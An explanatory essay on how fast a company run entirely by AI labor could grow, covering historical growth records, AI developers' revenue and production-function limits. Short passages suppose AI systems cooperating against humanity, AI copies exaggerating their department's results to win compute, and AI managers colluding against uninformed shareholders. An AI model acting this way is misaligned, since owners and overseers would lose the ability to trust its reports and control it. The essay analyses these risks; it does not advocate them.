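# How fast a company with fully automated cognitive labor could grow its revenue and capital

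## What is being asked, and why does it matter?

A fully automated firm is a company in which AI does all the cognitive labor, meaning every task a person could do from a computer, such as research, management, sales and design. People may still do its physical work. No such company exists yet. Economists and AI forecasters study the idea because companies today take years to find and train skilled staff, and a company that could copy its best AI workers at will might grow faster than any company before it. How much faster depends on ordinary commercial facts, such as how much customers will buy and how soon a chip factory can deliver.

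The answer bears on how power might concentrate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a single company among the actors that could end up with almost all global power, and warns that a company at the technological frontier could build an automated military very quickly if industry were growing explosively. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes a leading developer that keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Both routes rely on force. A lawful route would be for the company to sell things and reinvest the proceeds until nobody else has comparable resources. In an appendix to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research group Forethought rates one company outgrowing everyone else as less likely than one country doing so, but still "strikingly plausible".

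Growth speed matters because other people respond. Cotra notes that the top AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another. If a company has six months before its rivals can match its capabilities, it would end that period 1.7 times as large if it grew 3× a year, 3.2 times as large at 10× a year, and 10 times as large at 100× a year. Only the tenfold increase would come close to making it a different kind of company. These figures are the same whether shareholders, a chief executive or the AIs themselves control the company.

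### The company

The essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives the fullest description of such a company. All its workers and managers are AIs. The company can make a million copies of one excellent engineer, each with the same skills and judgment, and can copy whole teams that have worked well together. Filling a role costs only the compute (the computing hardware, or time on it) that the AI uses. The essay gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

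"Almost no cost per worker" is true of copying a trained AI, but running each copy takes hardware that the company must buy or rent and could have used for another copy. The essay suggests that it might be worth $100 billion a year in compute for Google to run the AI that replaces its chief executive. So a unit of labor in this company costs little, like a unit of electricity, but the total bill can still be enormous.

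The company is otherwise ordinary. It has customers, suppliers and shareholders, signs contracts and obeys the law. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the next fifteen years, describes many companies with a human board, human employees for some tasks and effectively no human managers. In this history, many firms keep people for physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. The company may sell access to its AI, as developers do now, or keep the AI to itself and sell what it produces. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that developers use only internally, argues that income from selling access may quickly be small compared with what the same systems could earn inside the company.

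Current AI falls short of this definition, but the gap is shrinking. When Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, the best model met 65% of the requirements for a human employee. The researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a colleague had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none reached the employee standard. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the human professional 15.8% of the time on a benchmark of paid freelance projects, compared with 2.5% for the best AI when the benchmark came out. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged AI "almost" as good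 as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

### Revenue, profit, capital and market value

People who say a company is growing fast may mean any of several things. Revenue is the money customers pay it over a period, and profit is what remains after costs. Money capital is its cash and other financial assets. Physical capital is its machines, buildings, vehicles, power plants and computers. Market value is the total price of its shares, which depends on what investors expect it to earn in future.

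A hypothetical company illustrates how much the growth rates of revenue and capital can differ. To keep the arithmetic simple, it pays no tax or dividends, borrows nothing, and has machines that do not wear out.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $20 billion | 2× |
| Profit | $2 billion | $6 billion | 3× |
| Money capital at year's end | $5 billion | $3 billion | 0.6× |
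| Physical capital at year's end | $10 billion | $18 billion | 1.8× |
| Market value at year's end | $60 billion | $90 billion | 1.5× |

Profit grew faster than revenue because costs rose only from $8 billion to $14 billion. The company then spent $8 billion on machines, more than its whole profit, so its cash fell while its physical capital rose. Investors had paid 30 times yearly profit for the shares, but by the end of the second year they expected slower growth and paid 15 times. Cash and physical capital together rose 40%, from $15 billion to $21 billion, while revenue doubled. The $6 billion increase equals the year's profit. To add capital faster than that, the company would have to borrow or sell new shares. A high market value helps because the company raises more money for each share it sells, but a rise in the share price does not by itself give the company more machines.

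News reports also use annualized revenue, or "run rate", which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Spending can be annualized in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI developer Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, or just under $40 billion annualized. The spending was growing 4× a year. If that growth was steady, the total for the last four quarters was only about $26 billion. The faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds its actual revenue or spending over the past year. At 10× a year, the run rate is nearly double the past year's total.

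### Growth factors and doubling times

A growth factor is a quantity's size at the end of a year divided by its size at the start, so 3× a year means tripling, or a rise of 200%. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For a growth factor g, it is 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
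|---|---|---|
| 1.05× | 14 years | 142 years |
| 2× | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 4.3 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| 100× | 1.8 months | 1.5 years |

Thousandfold growth would take a company from $10 billion of revenue to $10 trillion, far more than any company in history has had. Growing 10× a year instead of 3× would roughly halve the time this takes.

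A small company can grow much faster than the economy as a whole, because it can take sales from other companies and multiply many times over before it is a noticeable part of the economy. The two growth rates have to converge only once the company is a large part of the economy. So a company could grow tenfold in a year even if the forecast by the economists Moll and Imas (2026) in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* is right. They expect a very large leap in AI capabilities, but still think 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and call rates above 10% extremely unlikely.

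### Karnofsky's argument

Much of the interest in AI-run growth goes back to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. Earlier writers had worried mainly about AI vastly more intelligent than people. Karnofsky argued that AI with only human-level abilities could also defeat humanity, because it could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

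He starts from the premise that developing an AI takes far more compute than running it. He imagined an AI, built around 2036, that could do whatever a person working remotely can do. Using figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much compute such a system would need, he assumed 10^30 arithmetic operations to train it and 10^14 operations a second to run it. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

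The copies can then earn money by doing valuable work and use it to buy or rent more hardware. Karnofsky thought this could quickly take their number into the billions. They can also research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Eventually there might be a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

The copy count is an older estimate for a hypothetical machine, and it is proportional to its inputs. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. With the central figure and the same assumption about training, his 300 million copies become 30 million, though he adds that using the report's central assumptions throughout would have raised his count. Later estimates start from real systems. Epoch AI (2025) estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy, starting from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words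 or pieces of words) that GPT-5 produced each day. If one token is worth as much as one token of human thought, that output equals the work of 80 million people. If it is instead converted using the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person a known time, it equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covered only tasks that AI could already do.

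A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated that the AI chips allowed by projected worldwide memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 could, running the most capable models, supply the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers. The number of agents running at once is smaller, 33 to 171 million according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week. A company with a tenth of those chips would have the hours of 14 to 70 million people. So a workforce far larger than any existing employer's is no longer a speculative part of the argument, at least in hours, though these figures don't measure whether the work is good enough.

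Karnofsky writes that it is "hard to say how quickly" such AIs could develop new technologies or make money in markets, though he finds it quite possible that they would amass huge resources quickly. The growth rate depends heavily on how much each AI earns. In a simple example, the hardware for one AI worker costs $50,000, and the company reinvests all its earnings once a year. If each worker earns $50,000 a year after running costs, the workforce doubles annually. If each earns $500,000, it grows elevenfold. Both results assume that the hundred-millionth worker earns as much as the first and that the company can find enough hardware to buy.

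Li and Bye's analysis casts doubt on the first of those assumptions. If a fifth of the projected compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' annualized revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye call demand the key uncertainty and say there could be a glut of AI agents.

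Karnofsky's conclusion also does not directly apply to a single company. He counted all the world's AIs together because he supposed they might cooperate against humans, in which case it hardly matters which company runs them. But a company trying to outgrow everyone else has to compete with its rivals' AIs.

### Growth ceilings

A growth ceiling is the fastest the company could grow if only one limit applied. For example, customer demand sets one ceiling and the supply of chips sets another. When the company needs several inputs together and cannot make up for a shortage of one with more of another, the scarcest one determines how much it can produce, and the others are not fully used.

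AI chips are a good example. Each needs a logic die (the part that calculates), stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, measured by value, but a far smaller share of its logic dies. Doubling the output of logic dies would therefore have added almost nothing to the number of finished chips. Companies can ease such limits somewhat by redesigning a product to use less of whatever is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the same principle to entire economies, where tasks that are essential and hard to improve can hold back growth no matter how much everything else improves.

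If a company has no slack under any of its ceilings, the lowest one sets its growth rate. If demand would allow growth of 10× a year, finance 6× and chips 3×, the company grows 3× a year. Better salesmanship would then help very little, because chips would still limit growth.

The tightest limit also changes as the company grows, because a limit that doesn't constrain it at first may do so later. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. A single company could grow its compute faster than that by outbidding others for a larger share. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A company that held 5% and expanded its compute 10× a year while the world total grew 3.3×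 would hold 15% after one year and 46% after two, and about eight months later it would need every AI chip in the world. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the total, so to keep up its pace it would have to get more work out of each chip or pay for a faster build-out.

A fully automated company would certainly try to pay for a faster build-out, which makes the limits on its growth harder to estimate. It could assign millions of AI engineers to whichever limit is tightest. They might design a factory in days, but the concrete would still have to set and the machines would still have to arrive. Each limit therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from thinking and how much comes from physical work or other people's decisions.

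## How fast have the fastest-growing companies grown?

No company has yet run on AI labor alone, so the best available evidence on the limits to growth is how fast companies run by people have grown. In October 2025 Epoch AI looked for the fastest-growing US companies of the past fifty years. Because it had no complete database of company revenues, it asked three AI models (GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think), checked some of their answers by hand, and invited readers to send in any faster cases. This search may have missed obscure companies.

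The search left out companies that grew mainly through mergers and acquisitions. That is reasonable for measuring how fast a business can expand, since a merger only puts existing businesses under one owner. But an automated company with enough money could also buy other companies, and their revenue would add to its share of the world's resources as much as any other revenue. One owner's revenue can therefore grow faster than the revenue of the fastest-growing companies in this sample.

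### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Epoch AI found four companies that grew from under $1 billion to over $10 billion of yearly revenue in three years, which requires average growth of at least 2.15× a year. They were Google (2002–2005), Uber (2014–2017), the natural gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–2018) and the vaccine maker Moderna, whose revenue jumped in 2021 because of the pandemic. Google is a borderline case because its revenue rose from about $400 million to $6 billion over those years, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*, and $6 billion in 2005 is close to $10 billion only after adjusting for inflation. Google is the only one of the four that later reached $100 billion.

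The next tenfold increase has usually taken much longer. Seven US companies grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, with median growth of 1.3× a year. The one standout outside the US was ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, which took five years. The averages below assume exactly tenfold growth.

| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion | Average growth factor per year |
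|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 | 1.58× |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 1.39× |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 1.33× |
| Walmart | 9 | 1.29× |
| Google | 10 | 1.26× |

These averages include some short bursts of faster growth. Almost all of the growth at Nvidia, which designs AI chips, came in two years near the end of its eight-year period, when revenue rose slightly more than 2× a year from a base of about $28 billion. Epoch AI found only two other cases of a company with revenue above $10 billion (in 2024 dollars) more than doubling it in a year. The drug company Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 because of a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere went from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices spiked.

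Both companies' revenues leveled off and then fell over the following two years. Gilead's drug cured most of the patients who took it, so its sales left fewer patients to treat. Cheniere's revenue rose largely because gas became more expensive, and higher prices can double a company's revenue without it doubling its terminals or ships. Revenue growth of this kind is weak evidence of how fast a company can add physical capital.

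These cases give a rough base rate for how often a large company doubles its revenue in a year. If 200 US companies had revenue above $10 billion (in 2024 dollars) in a typical year, fifty years would include 10,000 company-years. There were four known doublings in that time, or one per 2,500 company-years. The 200 is a guess, and the search may have missed some doublings. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, a large company's chance of doubling its revenue in a given year would be only 0.4%.

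### Do larger companies grow more slowly?

Economists who study company growth often start from Gibrat's law, the rule that a company's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Under this rule, a company with $10 billion of sales is as likely to triple them in a year as one with $10 million. In its simplest form, growth is the sum of many small independent shocks, so the logarithm of the growth factor follows a bell curve.

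Neither prediction fits the data well. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (1996) reports that, among companies with similar sales, the logarithm of the growth factor follows an exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve. Growth rates also vary less among larger companies. The standard deviation of logarithmic growth, σ, follows the power law σ ∝ S^(−β), where S is a company's sales and β is a positive constant. This relation holds over seven orders of magnitude. Amaral et al. (2001) sorted companies by sales and found that the distribution had a similar shape in each size class but a different width. *The Growth of Business Firms* (2007) also reports heavier tails than the bell curve that Gibrat's law predicts.

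To see how much these two departures matter, suppose a hypothetical company has typical growth of zero and a σ of 0.2. Tripling means logarithmic growth of ln 3, or about 1.1. The company's chance of tripling in a year is about 1 in 50 million under a bell curve, but about 1 in 4,700 under an exponential distribution with the same σ. If β is 0.2, a company 32 times as large would have a σ of 0.1, and its chance under the exponential distribution would be about 1 in 11 million. Explosive growth is therefore far more common than the bell curve implies, but much rarer among larger companies.

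Averaging may narrow the spread, because a large company usually sells many products in many places and they seldom all boom in the same year. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* found the narrowing among makers of all kinds of products, which suggests that organizational structures common to all firms may affect growth more than differences in production do. If large companies grow steadily because large human organizations are hard to expand and redirect, a company that can copy whole teams of AI workers might escape the pattern. But averaging would still apply to it if it sold many unrelated products.

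These statistics come from ordinary companies in ordinary times. *Scaling behavior in economics* (Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, 1997) used data on every publicly traded US manufacturer from 1974 to 1993, and the average size of those companies stayed about the same throughout.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Of the companies in the historical sample, only Moderna clearly grew faster than the two leading AI developers have at a similar size. Anthropic's revenue is better documented than the other developer's because Anthropic went public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. The quarterly figures below come from *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), which used documents for investors, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), which used the later filings. The last column shows the growth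 factor over a year at the same pace.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth per quarter | Equivalent growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | | |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | 9.5× |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 85% (average of two quarters) | 12× |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 36× |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6× |

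Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If fourth-quarter revenue only equals the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion. Revenue in 2025 was probably under $5 billion, based on the two quarters in the table and Axios' estimate of a $9 billion run rate at the end of that year. Anthropic is therefore on course to grow about tenfold in one year. Google, Uber and Cheniere took about three years to grow tenfold, each starting from less than $1 billion.

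Some of that growth came from overtaking OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) removes this effect by adding the two companies' annualized revenues. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it had grown 3.5× in under eight months, to $105 billion. At that pace, it would grow about 7.5× in a year.

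This sum mixes two accounting methods. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so if the provider kept $20, OpenAI's revenue would be $80. US accounting rules allow both methods, and which one a company uses depends on its role in the sale, including whether it controls the customer relationship.

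The difference caused some confusion in September, when Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. That figure counted partner sales in full, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. By OpenAI's usual method, the total was about $50 billion. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* carries a Reuters report that the company had given investors this lower number. You and Bye's $105 billion is unaffected, because it predates the $70 billion figure and includes only a little over $40 billion for OpenAI. Ehsan puts Anthropic's run rate at about $71 billion at the end of September, so the two companies were almost the same size if Anthropic's method is used for both. Growth rates depend much less on the method, as long as a company sticks to one and the share of its sales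 that goes through partners stays about the same.

Both companies have slowed since the spring. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so its growth fell in dollars as well as in percentage terms. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters. Third-quarter growth would have been about 52% without them, so the price cuts and discounts explain only a small part of the slowdown. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions strong competition from OpenAI and cheaper models, many of them Chinese.

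More recent figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. That is a 25% rise in three months, a pace of about 2.4× a year. The 14% rise in October alone is a pace of about 5× a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's growth is consistent with that. But Anthropic calculates most of its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, so a single busy month can push it up sharply. The company warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly by a lot.

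OpenAI's growth has slowed more. Its revenue grew about 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), but its annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. That was 20% below the company's target, partly because customers did not like its newest model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Together, the latest figures for the two companies come to about $131 billion, 25% more than the August total.

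You and Bye offer one explanation for this stop-and-go pattern. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, and its annualized revenue reached $1 billion in 2023 after it launched ChatGPT. Growth then slowed to 3× in 2024. Around the end of 2025, coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough to set off a second surge. On this view, revenue jumps when AI becomes able to do a new kind of work, then grows more slowly as the likely customers finish adopting it. The autumn slowdown could be the end of the second surge or the start of a lasting decline in growth, and a few months of data aren't enough to tell which.

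### What carries over to an automated company

Past growth records are poor upper bounds on how fast a company can grow. In October 2025, OpenAI was projecting that its revenue would grow from $13 billion to $100 billion in three years. Epoch AI concluded from its sample that this would probably not happen, since no company had done it in fewer than five. Within about a year, Anthropic's run rate had risen from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months. A fast-growing company's run rate exceeds its revenue over the past year, but if Anthropic stopped growing now, it would still take in about $81 billion in 2027. Anthropic grew this fast with human managers and staff, although AI was already doing part of their work. A company that didn't need to hire could presumably grow at least as fast if it had an equally popular product and equal access to chips.

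That condition is hard to meet. Moderna's growth depended on a pandemic, Cheniere's on a jump in gas prices, and Anthropic's on a new kind of product that thousands of businesses wanted within months of each other. According to Ehsan, the number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September, about as fast as its revenue grew. Automating a company's staff would help it find and serve such customers, but would not by itself make them want what it sells.

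Revenue figures also don't show what limited a company's growth most. Tesla took seven years to grow its annual revenue from $10 billion to $100 billion while building car factories, and its accounts don't show whether the main constraint was a shortage of good managers and engineers or the wait for buildings, machinery and batteries. An automated Tesla could have grown much faster if the constraint was staff, but would have gained less if it was physical capital and supplies.

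The sample is also subject to a selection effect, because Epoch AI picked companies that had succeeded while thousands of others had not. A fully automated firm might be as exceptional as Google or Anthropic, but full automation alone would not guarantee that, especially if several rivals automated at about the same time. Its typical growth could be well below the record rates even if its best possible growth is above them.

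We have the least evidence about growth at the sizes that matter most for economic power. Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year from roughly $60 billion, the largest starting revenue for any such doubling in Epoch AI's search. Anthropic could soon break that record, since its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized. Beyond that size, the main examples are the big technology companies, with revenues in the hundreds of billions, which You and Bye say have recently grown 20–30% a year. At 25% a year, a company with $500 billion of revenue would need just over three years to double and more than ten to grow tenfold.

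## What would free cognitive labor change inside a company, and what would stay scarce?

The companies that set past growth records all had to find and train people as they grew. The economist Edith Penrose thought this need sets the basic limit on a company's growth. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), excerpted in Organizations and Markets (2009), she argued that a company can expand in a given period only as much as its existing managers can handle. It cannot hire more managers like them, because their value comes from having worked together at that company. Newcomers have to learn how the company works from people who are already busy running it. Kor and Mahoney (2004) read her argument as covering technical experts as well as top managers.

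Suppose each experienced manager can train one newcomer a year on top of other work, and the newcomer can train others a year later. The number of experienced managers can then double every year, so if each can oversee a fixed amount of business, the company can grow at most 2× a year. If training takes two years, the limit is about 1.4× a year. A company can hire faster than this for a while, but it will then have too few people who know how it works. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, a study of Japanese companies in US industries, therefore predicts that a company that grows unusually fast in one period should slow down in the next.

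Revenue can grow faster than the number of managers if each manager oversees more revenue. An AI developer can sell the same model to ten times as many customers without ten times as many managers, which presumably helps explain how Anthropic's revenue could grow about tenfold in a year. Penrose's limit is tighter for a company that has to open factories, shops or offices as it grows.

### Copying managers

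A fully automated firm would not have to train each manager separately. In Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, copies of an AI chief executive replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. Each copy starts with everything the original knows about the company, so a year of training shrinks to the time it takes to load a model onto a computer. The copies send what they learn to a central AI, which can combine their experience. The number of managers could then grow as fast as the compute available to run them.

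Somebody still has to learn each thing for the first time, and some of that learning is physical. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, describe a Japanese company that set out in 1985 to build a home bread-making machine. Its engineers compared X-rays of machine-kneaded and hand-kneaded dough and learned nothing useful. A software developer then spent months as an apprentice to a hotel's head baker, and she and the engineers needed another year to make the machine stretch and twist dough the way he did. An AI company might have to do something similar, but only once. Chatterji and his coauthors point out that a model's unwritten know-how is stored in its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), so copying the weights passes it on without anyone having to explain it.

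Copying would also affect how large a company can usefully become. Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist to avoid the costs of arranging every piece of work through the market, such as finding suppliers and agreeing on terms. If copying makes it cheaper to coordinate work internally, an automated company might do for itself much of what companies now buy from others. Patel doubts that a single company would necessarily take over the whole economy, because its internal plans need checking against real profits and losses, and a very large company can lose touch with what customers want.

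### Would the copies have conflicts of interest?

Patel also claims that an automated company would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when people acting on someone else's behalf pursue their own aims. A human sales manager, for example, may care more about a bonus or a promotion than about the company's profit. Copies of one AI have no separate careers, so they would plausibly compete with one another less than human managers do.

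But AIs with identical weights can receive different instructions and rewards. Patel himself suggests the company might give more capital and compute to departments that perform well. An AI trying to get more compute for its department would then have the same reason as a human manager to exaggerate the department's results. Head office could check by reviewing everything the department does, but that would also take compute.

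Copies can also fail to coordinate when they have no conflict. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an AI that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy, which it had written itself. If one AI can lose track of its own rules, thousands of copies working on different projects could start to act inconsistently. They could also all make the same mistake, whereas a mixed group of human managers would probably include someone who noticed it.

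The largest conflict might be between the AIs and the company's owners. In a footnote, Patel makes an exception for this case, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know "roughly nothing". If the copies all shared an aim that the owners did not, they would find it easier to cooperate against the owners. Such a conflict matters a great deal for who ends up with the company's wealth, but it need not slow its growth.

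### A thousand times the cognitive labor

Even perfectly coordinated AI workers need machines, materials, energy and physical work. Economists use a formula called a production function to calculate output from the amounts of each input. Suppose a company's production function gives a weight of 0.6 to cognitive labor and 0.4 to everything else, which roughly means that 60% of its costs are for cognitive labor. The company then gets a thousand times as much cognitive labor and no more of anything else.

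In a Cobb–Douglas function, 1% more of an input always raises output by the same percentage, however much of that input the company already has. For cognitive labor, that percentage is about 0.6% here. If C is cognitive labor and X is everything else, each relative to its starting amount, output is C^0.6 × X^0.4. A thousandfold rise in C alone multiplies output by 1,000^0.6, or about 63. Under this function, enough cognitive labor can make up for any shortage of machines.

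A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function allows for inputs that replace each other less easily. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they do. At an elasticity of 0.5, if cognitive labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, the company uses only 0.5% more of it relative to everything else. Output is then 1 / (0.6/C + 0.4/X), where C is cognitive labor and X is everything else. The arithmetic is the same as for a product that takes an hour to make, with 36 minutes of thinking followed by 24 minutes of physical work. Unlimited cognitive labor cuts the thinking time to zero, but the 24 minutes of physical work remain, so the company can make at most 2.5 times as many products.

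The table gives the increase in output for several elasticities. The Cobb–Douglas function is the case where the elasticity is exactly 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10× cognitive labor | Output with 1,000× | Output with unlimited cognitive labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 0.5 | 2.2× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 0.75 | 3.2× | 10× | 16× |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 4.0× | 63× | no limit |

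At an elasticity of 0.5, the company gets most of the possible gain from its first tenfold increase in cognitive labor. Going from tenfold to a thousandfold adds very little. The gain also depends on the kind of business. At the same elasticity, a software company with a weight of 0.9 on cognitive labor could increase its output tenfold, while a cement maker with a weight of 0.2 would gain only 25%.

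These are one-time gains. If the elasticity is 0.5, then once cognitive labor is abundant, output grows only as fast as the company's other inputs. For example, if its machines, materials and physical workforce grow 1.5× a year, its output does too. Under Cobb–Douglas, a company that expanded cognitive labor 10× a year and everything else 1.5× would grow its output 4.7× a year, for as long as it could add compute that fast. The company's maximum growth rate therefore depends heavily on which function is closer to the truth.

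### Weak links

Most of the evidence on this comes from whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which every product requires many tasks and each task is a potential weak link. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based on studies of how easily machines replace workers, most of which find elasticities well below 1. They also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably spend a growing share of their money on it.

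One study measured past automation by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that each industry has always needed and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. In US private business, the automated share rose from about a third of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines improved at automated tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If companies had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because machines would have kept improving at only the same third of tasks.

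The estimates are sensitive to ChatGPT's judgments. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6 percentage points shrink to 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. In the base case of Jones and Tonetti's January draft, automation raised output per person by 19% in about forty years, compared with steady growth. The March version's figure is 13% by 2060.

Jones and Tonetti's formula for the largest possible gain also applies to the example company. If tasks that make up a share s of costs become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. With s = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, the factor is 2.5, as shown in the table. For the US economy, they assume that cognitive tasks make up a third of GDP and that the elasticity is 0.3. Infinitely productive cognitive labor would then raise GDP by only 18%.

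In their model, growth is faster when automation keeps spreading to new tasks and also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Jones (2026) stresses in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

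*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this one assumption. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) agrees with much of Jones's reasoning but forecasts economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it assumes earlier automation.

Weak links are less of a problem for a fully automated firm than for the economy, for two reasons. First, some of the weak links that Jones describes are cognitive, such as deciding which hypothesis to test, and by definition AI does all such work in this company. Second, the company can hire electricians away from other employers, while the economy as a whole is limited to the electricians it has. As long as the company is small, it can expand "everything else" as fast as it can pay for it and put it to use. The economy's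 weak links limit the company only once it employs a large share of the electricians.

### Which weak links really matter?

Only some of the tasks that AI cannot do will hold a company back. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes ever more valuable. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and customer support, can stay at a fixed level without stopping growth or becoming extremely expensive. At a chip company, testing chips is bottleneck work, since ten times as many chips need roughly ten times as much testing, while running the staff canteen is closer to supplementary work.

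In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does research, output grows at 1 + 1/β times the rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β = 3, compute growing 30% a year would mean output growing 40% a year. In both cases, output growth is explosive only if compute growth is.

This result is much more optimistic than Jones and Tonetti's case in which people must always do 3% of tasks. In that case, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. The results differ mainly because Restrepo assumes that, with enough computing power, AI can do any task, including physical ones by controlling machines. He counts the energy AI needs as part of compute. A firm that has automated all its cognitive labor but still relies on people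 for physical work cannot yet do every task with AI, so it cannot grow simply by adding chips.

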